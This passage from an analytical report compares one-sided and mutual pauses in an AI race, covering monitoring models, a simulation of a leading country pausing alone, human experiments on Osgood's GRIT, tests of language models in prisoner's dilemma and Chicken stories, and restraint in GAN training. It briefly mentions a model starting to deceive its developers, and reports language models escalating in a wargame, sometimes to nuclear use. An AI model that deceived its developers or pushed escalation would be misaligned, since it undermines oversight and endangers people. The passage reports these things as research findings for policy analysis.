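A cap on the total computing power in A's data centres would be much simpler, because B could check it by tracking chips through the supply chain, without special hardware. But the cap would control capability only loosely. As algorithms improve, A can build stronger systems with the same chips, and it can use its existing AI to speed up those improvements.

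### When inspections are dangerous

Letting a rival monitor a limit can be unsafe. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a limit needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival learns how to attack or outbuild the side it monitors. A limit fails if no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

In their model, the limited state decides in each period whether to build up secretly. If payoffs in the next period count as much as those in this one, it keeps the limit when

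[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in that period, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most that the limited state can gain by keeping the limit. The state loses S if the rival catches it, or if the build-up succeeds and becomes public.

Suppose G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20. The rival then needs a detection rate of at least 39% if λ is 10%, and at least 94% if λ is 20%. If any monitoring above 70% would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, only the slower technology, where λ is 10%, can be limited. In the deals that Coe and Vaynman study, the monitoring side offers concessions in return. But nobody has promised A anything for a one-sided limit, so S can come only from what A gains if B stays calm.

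Their clearest example is Iraq. Its restraint wasn't voluntary, because the victors of the 1991 Gulf War required it to disarm, but it had the same problem of proving its compliance. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. Yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so the fear that its restraint was temporary had some basis.

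This tension also qualifies Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that perfect transparency would keep the peace, since a state may have good reason to refuse that much transparency. States that limited arms mostly chose weapons their rivals could count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could observe, but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are not large physical objects and look much like civilian technology.

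AI has features of both. Large data centres are visible and often belong to civilian companies, so inspectors might see fewer military secrets there than on a military base. But a close inspection could show B how to build better models and so help it catch up with A. Aarne and Petrie hope that checks built into the chips could confirm a single fact, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the rest.

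### Changes of government and the risk of exposure

Even a state that has proved its good intentions may change its mind. If p is the chance that a restrained A becomes ambitious before it gains its advantage, B should wait only if

p ≤ c/V_B

If c is 20 and V_B is 100, the limit is 20%. If A has a 5% chance of turning ambitious each year, the total risk is 19% after four years and 23% after five. A signal that reassures B about an advantage four years away would therefore fail if the advantage were five years away.

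Patell and Guest apply this condition to the case in which a large penalty makes both types keep their promise. But a change of government shouldn't matter there unless the new leaders value domination more than avoiding the penalty. The condition matters more when B relies on A's good character. If A caps its capability, B has to consider how quickly a new government could lift the cap. It could restart a paused training run in a day, but would need years to build data centres and chip factories that its predecessor chose not to build. American restraint on missile accuracy was easy to reverse partly because the research had continued.

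A signal strong enough to convince B may also leave A exposed. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over this problem. Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, expect competition even between states that mean no harm. Others reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but is not too dangerous to send.

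Suppose A gains 20 if its cap calms B, but loses 60 if B is ambitious and exploits the cap. The cap is worthwhile if A puts the chance that B is ambitious below 25%. If B is so suspicious that only a cap twice as deep will convince it, and A's possible loss doubles to 120, that chance must be below about 14%. A therefore needs to be more confident that B isn't ambitious when B is more suspicious.

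Yoder and Haynes ran laboratory experiments to test Andrew Kydd's model of this problem. In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A real cap on capability fits that condition better than spending money does, because the cap makes an ambitious A give up a chance to dominate, which a restrained A never wanted.

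## Simulation: a leading AI country that pauses alone

A government considering a pause on its own will want to know how long it can hold back before its rival catches up, and how much danger the pause would remove. The theory so far gives conditions but no estimate of how long a pause can last. Gan simulates both one-sided and mutual pauses in his model of a leading and a following country, so the two can be compared directly.

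### Earlier race models

Earlier work on risky technology races focused more on when competitors cut corners than on how long one of them could wait. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers who race towards a prize in about 100 steps. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to save money and move 1.5 times as fast. If a developer that skipped precautions wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned.

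With the paper's payoffs and a 50% chance of disaster, each developer earns an average of 51 per step if both are careful and 38.5 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 0.6 and its rival earns 76, because the careful one always loses the race. Han and colleagues find that when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers who copy their more successful rivals end up skipping the precautions, although they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

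The proposed remedy is a voluntary pledge that binds a developer only if its rival also signs, with penalties for anyone who signs and then breaks it. The pledge produces more safety in this range than punishment alone, and it leaves developers free to take risks when the danger is small. But because the pledge is mutual, it does nothing for a developer that holds back alone.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study races between countries. According to Gan, they ask how the risk depends on what the countries know about each other's capabilities and on how decisive winning is. Gan's own model follows the two rivals month by month.

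### How the simulated race works

Capability runs from 0, where AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and reaches 1 in 18 months at full speed. The first half of the scale takes 15 of those months because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The leader uses half of its computing power for this research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause.

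A catastrophe can come about in two ways. A model already in use may cause one, and the longer it runs, the more this risk adds up. Gan calls this the state hazard. The step hazard arises when a country trains a stronger model, which may behave in ways that its developers can't foresee. It depends on how much capability the country gains, however long that takes. If F is capability and F′ is the speed at which it grows, the hazard per month is

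[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

The functions h and k give the size of the two hazards at each level of capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. At the leader's normal rate, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S and so cuts the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. If the leader pauses and moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, S grows a little over twice as fast, and a year of research cuts the danger to about 11%. The pause also removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues at the level where the leader stopped.

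The follower starts six months behind, and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's normal rate. Its capability grows through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader, for example by using the leader's algorithms. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, so it helps the follower more the further behind it is, and not at all once it has caught up.

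Many of the inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes ways for the United States to slow down its AI companies. The group offered the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe for a country developing at full speed only "for the sake of example". Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the simulation is better for comparing policies than for predicting how dangerous any of them would be.

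### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Both estimates can be true if China's progress depends enough on advances spreading from the United States, because a pause would leave fewer new advances to spread.

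Let G be the gap between the two countries and a the speed of the follower's own research. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. Closing a small piece of it, dG, therefore takes dG/(a + δG) months. Adding up these times from the starting gap G₀ down to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. The raw lead is the time the follower would need to catch up at its starting speed, which is G₀/(a + δG₀). The follower slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. The actual catch-up time is therefore the raw lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, which is always above 1 and grows with u.

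With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, this factor is 2. That gives a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 0.13, so diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The table shows what happens after the leader stops, from a starting gap of 100 points.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed (points per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
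| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an input and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion that would explain it. Diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the raw lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. He notes that he inferred his figure for this share from the model and did not measure it directly. If China relies less on American work than he assumes, a pause would use up the American lead sooner. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months.

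The leader can also slow the follower's catch-up. If it halves the follower's own research, for example by restricting chip exports, u doubles and the catch-up time rises to about 16.4 months. Halving diffusion, through better protection of the leader's algorithms, has nearly the same effect. In the full simulation, where research speeds up over time, the gains are smaller, and halving diffusion gives a catch-up time of 14.9 months.

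The follower in this model races at full speed whatever the leader does, so the leader's pause slows it only by leaving it less to copy. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would also choose to slow down, suggesting that it might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. The simulation can't test this hope, but the pause would work better if China did slow down, and worse if China used the pause to put more money into its own research.

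### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader slows to a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, so the follower never catches up as long as v is at least a. In the example, a is 3.4 points a month and the leader's normal speed is 16.7, so the leader can slow to about a fifth of its normal speed and stay ahead indefinitely. At a tenth of its normal speed, it loses the lead after about 16 months.

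A leader that slows down can stay ahead but have less time in reserve. At half its normal speed, it keeps a gap of about 37 points, but its catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under seven. If it later needed to stop completely, for instance because its newest model had started to deceive its developers, it would have only that long before its rival caught up.

In the full simulation, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The threshold is this low partly because the follower's own research, at the same capability and date, is only 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed. Gan also assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so the leader can match the follower's pace with less than 2% of the computing power it uses for research at full speed.

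### Comparing one-sided and mutual pauses

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the first column of figures, the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the top of the capability scale. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself.

| Policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
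|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader alone slows down, with 5% of computing on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
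| Leader alone slows down as far as it can while staying ahead, with 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
| Leader alone caps its risk per month | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone uses only older models in its research | 87% | 97% |

If the danger ends with the first arrival, pausing alone for 12 months does nearly as well as pausing together. Both cut the risk from 80% to below 30%, and the follower's participation lowers it by only two more percentage points.

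One reason is that most of the benefit comes from the leader's safety research, which is the same in both cases. Pausing without doing any safety research reduces the risk only to 71%. A leader that doesn't slow down, but raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power by taking the extra from its customers, reduces the risk to 57% without losing any of its lead.

The other reasons are assumptions that favour the one-sided pause. The follower starts below the level at which Gan counts its systems as dangerous and reaches that level only at the end of the 12 months, so its racing adds no danger during the leader's pause. If systems slightly behind the frontier could already cause a catastrophe, a mutual pause would have a larger advantage. The leader also finishes quickly once it restarts, because its computing power has quadrupled during the pause. It needs only about 11 more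 months instead of 18, and the danger from the follower also ends when the leader finishes.

Others see that burst of speed as a threat. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a post about the AI Futures Project's main proposal, warns that an ineffective pause can leave a country worse off than before. The country may have used up its lead and its political support for pausing, while accumulated computing power makes later development faster and more dangerous. In Gan's model, step hazard depends only on how much capability the leader gains. Gaining it twice as fast is no more dangerous in itself, although it leaves less time for safety research. If speed also makes mistakes more likely, the 29% is too low.

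The one-sided pause also does worse if development is slower from the start. When Gan lengthens the full-speed race from 18 months to 36, the leader can still pause for only about 12 months. Even when timed as well as possible, this pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% if both race. A mutual pause of 24 months would lower the chance to 26%.

### What happens after 12 months

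After 12 months the follower catches up, so a leader that insists on staying ahead has to restart. Two countries that pause together have no such deadline. In the main scenario, the risk falls to 7% if they pause for 24 months and to 2.3% if they pause for 36. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that domestic restraint can gain "at most a year or so" unless China also regulates, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

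A leader that misses the deadline can still win. Gan also considers a leader that stands still for 36 months while the follower races. The follower overtakes it, but then has nobody to copy from and has to rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts with 64 times its original computing power and finishes first, in month 39.6.

Whether the leader can wait longer than 12 months therefore depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead. If the follower could use it to disarm or dominate the leader, 12 months is the limit. If only the first country to reach the top of the scale gains a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could wait much longer in this scenario. It would still face danger from the follower's systems, which would be more advanced than its own and have had less safety research.

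The leader can delay the deadline by reducing diffusion. If it halves the rate, it can pause alone for 15.2 months, and the risk falls from 29% to 18%. Gan doesn't account for the cost or feasibility of doing this. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are still far from being able to protect their models from theft by other governments. A pause could also help with this, since a company that races ahead before it can protect its models may have its strongest system stolen by China soon after building it.

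### When the danger outlasts the leader's finish

The results so far depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish makes the other one safe. Gan suggests the winner might do this through a "defensive intervention", and says clearly that this is an assumption, not a result of the model. The winner would have to stop a rival's AI projects or protect the whole world against them, and a nuclear-armed rival might resist.

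Without that assumption, the one-sided pause hardly helps. The risk is 94%, compared with 99% if both race. A 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 79%, which is still very high. With either pause, the leader becomes much safer, but the follower goes on to build equally capable systems with far less safety knowledge.

The follower's safety knowledge then matters more than whether it joins the pause. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, a 12-month pause by the leader alone would leave a risk of 62%. If the follower instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%, well below the 79% for a 24-month mutual pause without such sharing. A leader can publish its safety research without an agreement, although it can't make the follower use it. The published methods would also have to make systems safer without making them more capable,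 or they would speed up the follower.

A leader that slows as far as it can while staying ahead also does better here than one that pauses. The risk is 67%, the lowest figure in the second column, because the follower has so little to copy that it takes almost four years to finish, and its safety knowledge grows every month. But when the danger ends with the first arrival, the same policy is much worse than a 12-month pause, at 67% compared with 29%. Almost all of that 67% comes from the follower, which has years to cause a catastrophe before anyone finishes. A government would need to know which assumption was right before choosing between a short pause and a long slowdown.

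### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

Two of the one-sided limits in the table are worse than racing. A cap on the leader's risk per month raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that the leader may use only older models in its research raises it to 87%. Both rules work as intended on the leader. If Gan leaves the follower out of the simulation, the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule lowers it to 68%.

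The problem with these rules is their timing. Early on, the leader's systems are not very dangerous and the rules hardly affect it. Near the top of the scale, the rules slow it sharply, and the follower, which has no such rules, catches up. Two countries then have extremely capable systems at the same time, and the follower has less safety knowledge. The follower's share of the total rises from 13 percentage points in an open race to 47 under the cap and 36 under the rule on older models. The leader does much better by devoting 5% to capability research throughout, because a fixed limit on research computing spreads the delay over the whole period.

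This result counts against a cap on risk, the AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal regulation. The group wants the slowdown to come late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. But Gan keeps the cap fixed, whereas under the group's proposal the United States could relax it if China accelerated. The group also accepts that extra time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models, and the follower in Gan's simulation copies a great deal. His simulation is therefore a strong argument against a fixed risk cap in a country with a close rival, but a weaker one against a cap that the government adjusts as the rival moves.

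### Why a mutual pause also expires

The AI Futures Project prefers a mutual limit, which its *AI 2040* (2026) sets out in a scenario called Plan A. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

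Gan asks whether two countries would keep to such a pause voluntarily. In his example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, both race again and the cheater gets 1. Cheating therefore brings no gain on average if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

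The time available for detection shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, even though the gap between the two countries stays the same. A follower that started to cheat at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to close the gap, compared with 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors have to work harder to reach 32% in less time, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If the countries also agree to match their safety research, both gain more from the pause, and in one illustration it lasts 25.5 months.

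In the main example, a mutual pause therefore lasts about seven months longer than a one-sided one, but far less than the five years in Plan A. The advantage may be even smaller, because Gan assumes that a secret advance by the leader would always take 12 months to become decisive. If growing computing power shortened that time too, the mutual pause could end after 12.4 months, about when a leader pausing alone would have to restart.

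Both kinds of pause are harder when the rivals are closely matched. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader and no need for diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. A one-sided pause could last no longer than that. A mutual pause couldn't start at the original monitoring cost, but it could if that cost were halved.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, which give a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% in his simulation. When he uses the simulated risks instead, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even if it catches the follower cheating, because restarting would bring back a race that would probably end in disaster. Holding back is then the leader's best reply to a racing rival, as it was in some of the race-or-pause games. But the follower has no reason to fear a restart, so no amount of monitoring can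 deter it from cheating.

After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the leader to prefer restarting, so its threat to restart becomes believable. At the original monitoring cost, the countries can then sustain a mutual pause only until month 10.4, earlier than the leader would have to restart if it had paused alone.

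## Experiments: one-sided restraint among people, language models and trained networks

Gan's simulated follower can't choose to hold back, but an experiment can leave the other side free to respond. Psychologists have run such experiments with people since the Cold War, and much of their work tests a single proposal.

### Osgood's proposal

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested how one side could wind down a conflict without waiting for an agreement. He called his method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A psychology textbook from Macmillan summarises how it begins, with an announcement and then a small concession. If state A used it in the drone race, the steps would be:

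1. A announces that it and B have interests in common and that it intends to reduce tension.
2. A makes a small concession, such as grounding ten of its 100 drones. It says beforehand what it will do and then does it, even if B hasn't responded.
3. A keeps enough drones to retaliate.
4. If B makes a concession too, A follows with a slightly larger one. If B takes advantage, A retaliates in proportion and then offers to start again.

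A's first concession is a one-sided limit, which becomes mutual if B answers. (Kennedy's 1963 halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere is the best-known real initiative of this kind.)

The payoffs in the drone table show why Osgood kept the option to retaliate. In that table, a state gets 4 if it alone accelerates, 3 if both limit, 2 if both accelerate and 1 if it alone limits. Suppose A and B play ten rounds. If A limits every time, B gets 40 by always accelerating and only 30 by always limiting.

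A could instead play tit-for-tat, which means limiting in the first round and then copying B's previous move. B now gets 4 + (9 × 2) = 22 by always accelerating, and still gets 30 by always limiting. A also risks much less, because if B always accelerates, A gets 19 under tit-for-tat, compared with 10 if it never retaliates and 20 if it never limits.

By the mid-1960s, several laboratory studies had found that people who care mainly about their own score or about winning exploit an opponent who cooperates unconditionally. Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965) reported in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* that this happened often.

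### Testing GRIT in the laboratory

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test of GRIT in 1968, and psychologists at Ohio University ran a series of them about a decade later. In one, Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each faced an opponent that followed one of four programmed strategies:

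- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, an announcement of specific choices and some retaliation when exploited;
- a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive;
- tit-for-tat, without any communication;
- cooperation in half of the rounds, as a control.

GRIT produced more cooperation than any other strategy. It did better than tit-for-tat, which also rewards cooperation and punishes exploitation but makes no announcements, and this suggests that announcements help. The announcements also had to be honest, because the deceptive strategy did worse. GRIT worked as well with groups as with individuals, which is encouraging because governments decide in groups and earlier research had sometimes found groups less cooperative.

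In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time and announced nothing, and by the end the difference between GRIT and the other strategies had disappeared. GRIT's good start therefore gave it no lasting advantage over an opponent that had begun badly but then cooperated consistently.

A state that limits itself first is exposed, because its rival can see the limit before deciding what to do. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested this with 96 people. In each round, some chose before a simulated opponent, some at the same time and some after it. The opponent cooperated in half of the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either kept cooperating half the time or switched to announced conciliation with some retaliation. In the last ten, it always cooperated.

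GRIT produced more cooperation than the control in all three orders of play, even when people knew that the opponent had cooperated, so they could exploit it without risk in that round. The difference lasted through the final ten rounds, when the opponent no longer retaliated. In the control condition, the people who chose second cooperated less than the others.

Lindskold and Finch's *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (1981) came closest to comparing an offer of a mutual limit with an announcement of a one-sided one. The 48 participants played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time, then received one of two handwritten notes or no note. One note said in effect that the opponent would cooperate if the participant did. The other said that the opponent would cooperate, because both had to do so to get the most points.

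Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated. This may be because an opponent that always cooperates keeps an unconditional promise but shows that it never meant a conditional one, since nothing happens to a player who ignores the condition. The unconditional note also gave a reason for cooperating, which the conditional note did not, so the explanation may have mattered as much as the promise.

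### The role of retaliation

The evidence that GRIT needs retaliation is weaker than the evidence that it needs honest announcements. The 1978 and 1979 experiments combined the two, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. In another experiment of the period, the opponent answered a player's first penalty with an equal penalty, a fixed penalty of 5 or 20 points, or no penalty, and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players who had received an equal penalty were at first more cooperative than those who had received a fixed one, but the effect soon faded, perhaps because the opponent did nothing when players exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

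Santa Barbara (1972) studied pairs of real players instead of programmed opponents, and found that the pairs that reached a high level of cooperation combined cooperative signals with firmness. This fits Osgood's advice, but pairs already inclined to cooperate may have found it easier to be firm without causing offence.

These results are compatible with the exploitation that Shure and colleagues found. The opponent in Lindskold's experiment stopped retaliating only after ten rounds in which exploiting it could bring a penalty, and players had no way of knowing that the penalties had ended. A state that has publicly given up its means of retaliation is in a different position, because its rival knows from the start that the state can't strike back.

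The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of relative strength. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same choices and payoffs, so neither makes a concession from a position of strength or weakness. In the models of an AI race, however, a one-sided pause is much safer for a leader than for a competitor level with its rival.

The stakes are also tiny. A player who is exploited loses a few points and can retaliate in the next round, whereas a state that loses most of its missiles in a first strike may be unable to retaliate. And because the opponents were programs, there were no voters or generals to press them to stop making concessions. The experiments are good evidence that people often respond to announced restraint, but they don't show that a government would keep up its restraint long enough to get a response.

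### Which language models choose restraint

Language models can make thousands of such choices in a day. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five of them to run eight imaginary nations in a wargame. All five models escalated to some degree. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Since every nation was free to escalate, the game couldn't isolate how a nation responds to a rival that holds back.

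Cobben and colleagues put simpler choices to 15 models released in 2025 or earlier. They started from 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved several parties with their own interests, matched them to simple games, wrote 1,816 stories and then removed the weaker ones. Of the remaining stories, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas. Only some of these are about weapons. In one of the others, two companies choose between delaying an AI platform that will run power grids and releasing it before its safety work is finished.

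Each model reads a story from one side's point of view and recommends a choice, then does the same for the other side. It gets no information about who the opponent is. In the story about autonomous drones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting them, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

The next table shows how often some of the models chose cooperation for both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both hold back. In the Stag Hunt, it means both choose the option that is best if the other side chooses it too. For the last column, the researchers gave the model only the payoffs, without the story.

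| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Stag Hunt, story | Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 98% | 70% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 84% | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 79% | 72% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 59% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 18% | 85% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 8% | 26% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 2% | 20% | 0% |

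Across all 15 models, both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and neither did in 32%. In most of the rest, the model cooperated on one side but not the other, although the game gives both sides the same incentives.

The models' restraint does not follow the incentives closely. Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back in a Stag Hunt, but it is never the best reply in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held back far more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. Gemini 3 Flash held back more often in the Stag Hunt, in line with the theory.

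### What changes a model's choice

Most of the restraint disappears when the researchers remove the story. Among the 14 models they tested with and without it, average mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls from about 50% to 3%. Even adding numerical payoffs to the full story reduces the share of jointly best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by about 11 percentage points.

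The models understand the game. When asked to classify the scenarios, GPT-5.1 named the right game 96.5% of the time, although it had an advantage because it had written the stories. The models' training text contains many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, so a table of payoffs may prompt the textbook answer, while a story about killer drones may prompt the kind of answer people give when lives are at stake. Whatever the reason, the models' choices are poor evidence of what a rival government would do. They are more useful as a warning that the same model may recommend restraint or a race depending on how an official words the question.

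The written reasoning of four models is consistent with this. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common when the two sides reached the best joint outcome than when they did not, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. This is only a correlation, and the models may not have chosen for the reasons they wrote down.

Cobben and colleagues also paired different models by combining the choices each had already made. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fell by an average of 13 percentage points, and by 44 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates for the separate models imply that if Claude Opus 4.5 advised A and Grok 4.1 Fast advised B, A would hold back while B raced in nearly 90% of the stories. Two governments that relied on different models could therefore end up with a one-sided limit that neither planned.

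None of this shows how a model responds to a rival's restraint, because the models chose without knowing what the other side would do. A further test of six models comes closer to showing this. The researchers told each side that the other had signed a binding contract to cooperate, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties for breaking it. In a milder version, the other side had only sent a message that it intended to cooperate.

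In Chicken, both versions backfired. Crashes, in which both sides choose the aggressive option, rose from 6% of cases to 26% with the message and 38% with the contract. So a model told that its rival was bound to swerve went straight ahead at least 38% of the time. Theory predicts this for Chicken, because the more credible a rival's restraint is, the safer it is to exploit.

The crashes result from the design of the test, in which each side was told that the other would swerve. If only A had actually committed to swerving, the same choice by B would have given B an easy win and left A with the loss.

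Across all six games, the contract raised the share of jointly best outcomes by three percentage points, so it did better in some of the other games. Advice from a respected mediator to cooperate raised the share by 31 points, but a model that follows such advice may only be doing what the prompt tells it. The test also has no later rounds, so A can't retaliate and B can't learn from A's record, two things that GRIT relies on.

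### Limiting one of two competing networks

Engineers often have to stabilise a contest between two neural networks, and one successful method restrains only one of them. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces fake data, such as images, while a discriminator scores how fake each item looks. Training adjusts the generator to lower the scores of its fakes and the discriminator to tell fakes from real data. Ideally, the two settle where the fakes match the real data and the discriminator gives both the same score, but in practice they may keep circling that point.

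*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) explains this with a very simple example. All the real data are the number 0. The generator produces a single number, θ, and the discriminator scores it by multiplying it by a slope, ψ. If θ is above 0, training makes the slope positive, so that the fake gets a high score, and moves θ down towards 0. The slope is steepest just as θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. The slope then has to turn negative to give fakes below 0 a high score, and the cycle repeats.

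Near the balance point, where θ and ψ are both 0, the equations are:

θ′ = −cψ

ψ′ = cθ − γψ

The constant c depends on how the designer scores success, and is 0.5 in the original version of the method. The penalty γ pulls the discriminator's slope back towards zero and does not affect the generator. These equations are the same as the earlier ones for hiding and searching for drones, with restraint on one side only.

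Without the penalty, the two networks circle the balance point forever, and if both update at the same time in discrete steps, the circles grow. Each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + h²c²), where h is the step size. With h at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the distance grows to about 3.5 times its starting value in 1,000 steps.

For steps of this size, any penalty a little above 0.025 (the product hc²) makes the circles shrink instead.

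Real networks have millions of adjustable numbers, and Mescheder and colleagues prove a more limited result for them. Penalising steep slopes in the discriminator's score around the real data alone, or around the generated data alone, is enough to make training converge if it starts near the balance point. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data and that the discriminator can detect any departure from them. It doesn't show that training will get near the balance point.

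In the experiments, image generators trained without a penalty were soon producing only a few kinds of picture. Penalising the discriminator around the real data allowed stable training on photographs in 1,000 categories and on high-resolution portraits of celebrities.

### Limits on the discriminator that fail

Other limits on the discriminator don't stop the circling in the simple example. One popular method sets a hard cap on the slope. The best slope then jumps from one end of the permitted range to the other whenever θ passes 0, and training keeps adjusting the slope toward it. A hard cap stops Richardson's arms race because each side's growth there drives the other's. When two networks circle, the cap limits the slope's steepness, but nothing moves them toward the balance point.

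Another method pulls the slope towards a fixed nonzero value. It also fails in the example, although engineers have used it successfully on real images.

Changing one network's learning speed doesn't help either. If the generator learns at half its normal rate, the equations without a penalty still describe a closed loop, but each circuit takes about 40% longer. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that giving the two networks different learning speeds didn't make them converge in this example.

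Later work suggests that more than one penalty is useful in practice. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) combine penalties with a different objective that compares each fake's score with a real item's. They prove that training converges near the balance point, which most earlier objectives of this type do not guarantee. Their simplified system also beat StyleGAN2, an established image generator, on four standard image datasets.

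*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), which follows their recommendations, penalises the discriminator around both the real and the generated data. Near the balance point, the two almost coincide, so one penalty covers both. Early in training, the generated data may be far from the real data, and a penalty around the real data alone lets the discriminator become very steep around the generated data. Both penalties still restrain only the discriminator, and the designers gradually reduced them from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

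A one-sided limit is therefore enough to stabilise some contests between adaptive opponents, if it pulls in the right direction. But the designer of a GAN, unlike a government, controls both sides and sets the limit from outside, so the discriminator can't drop it to gain an advantage. The penalty also puts the discriminator at no disadvantage once training has settled, because the slope is then zero anyway, whereas a state that caps its drones may face a stronger rival for years.

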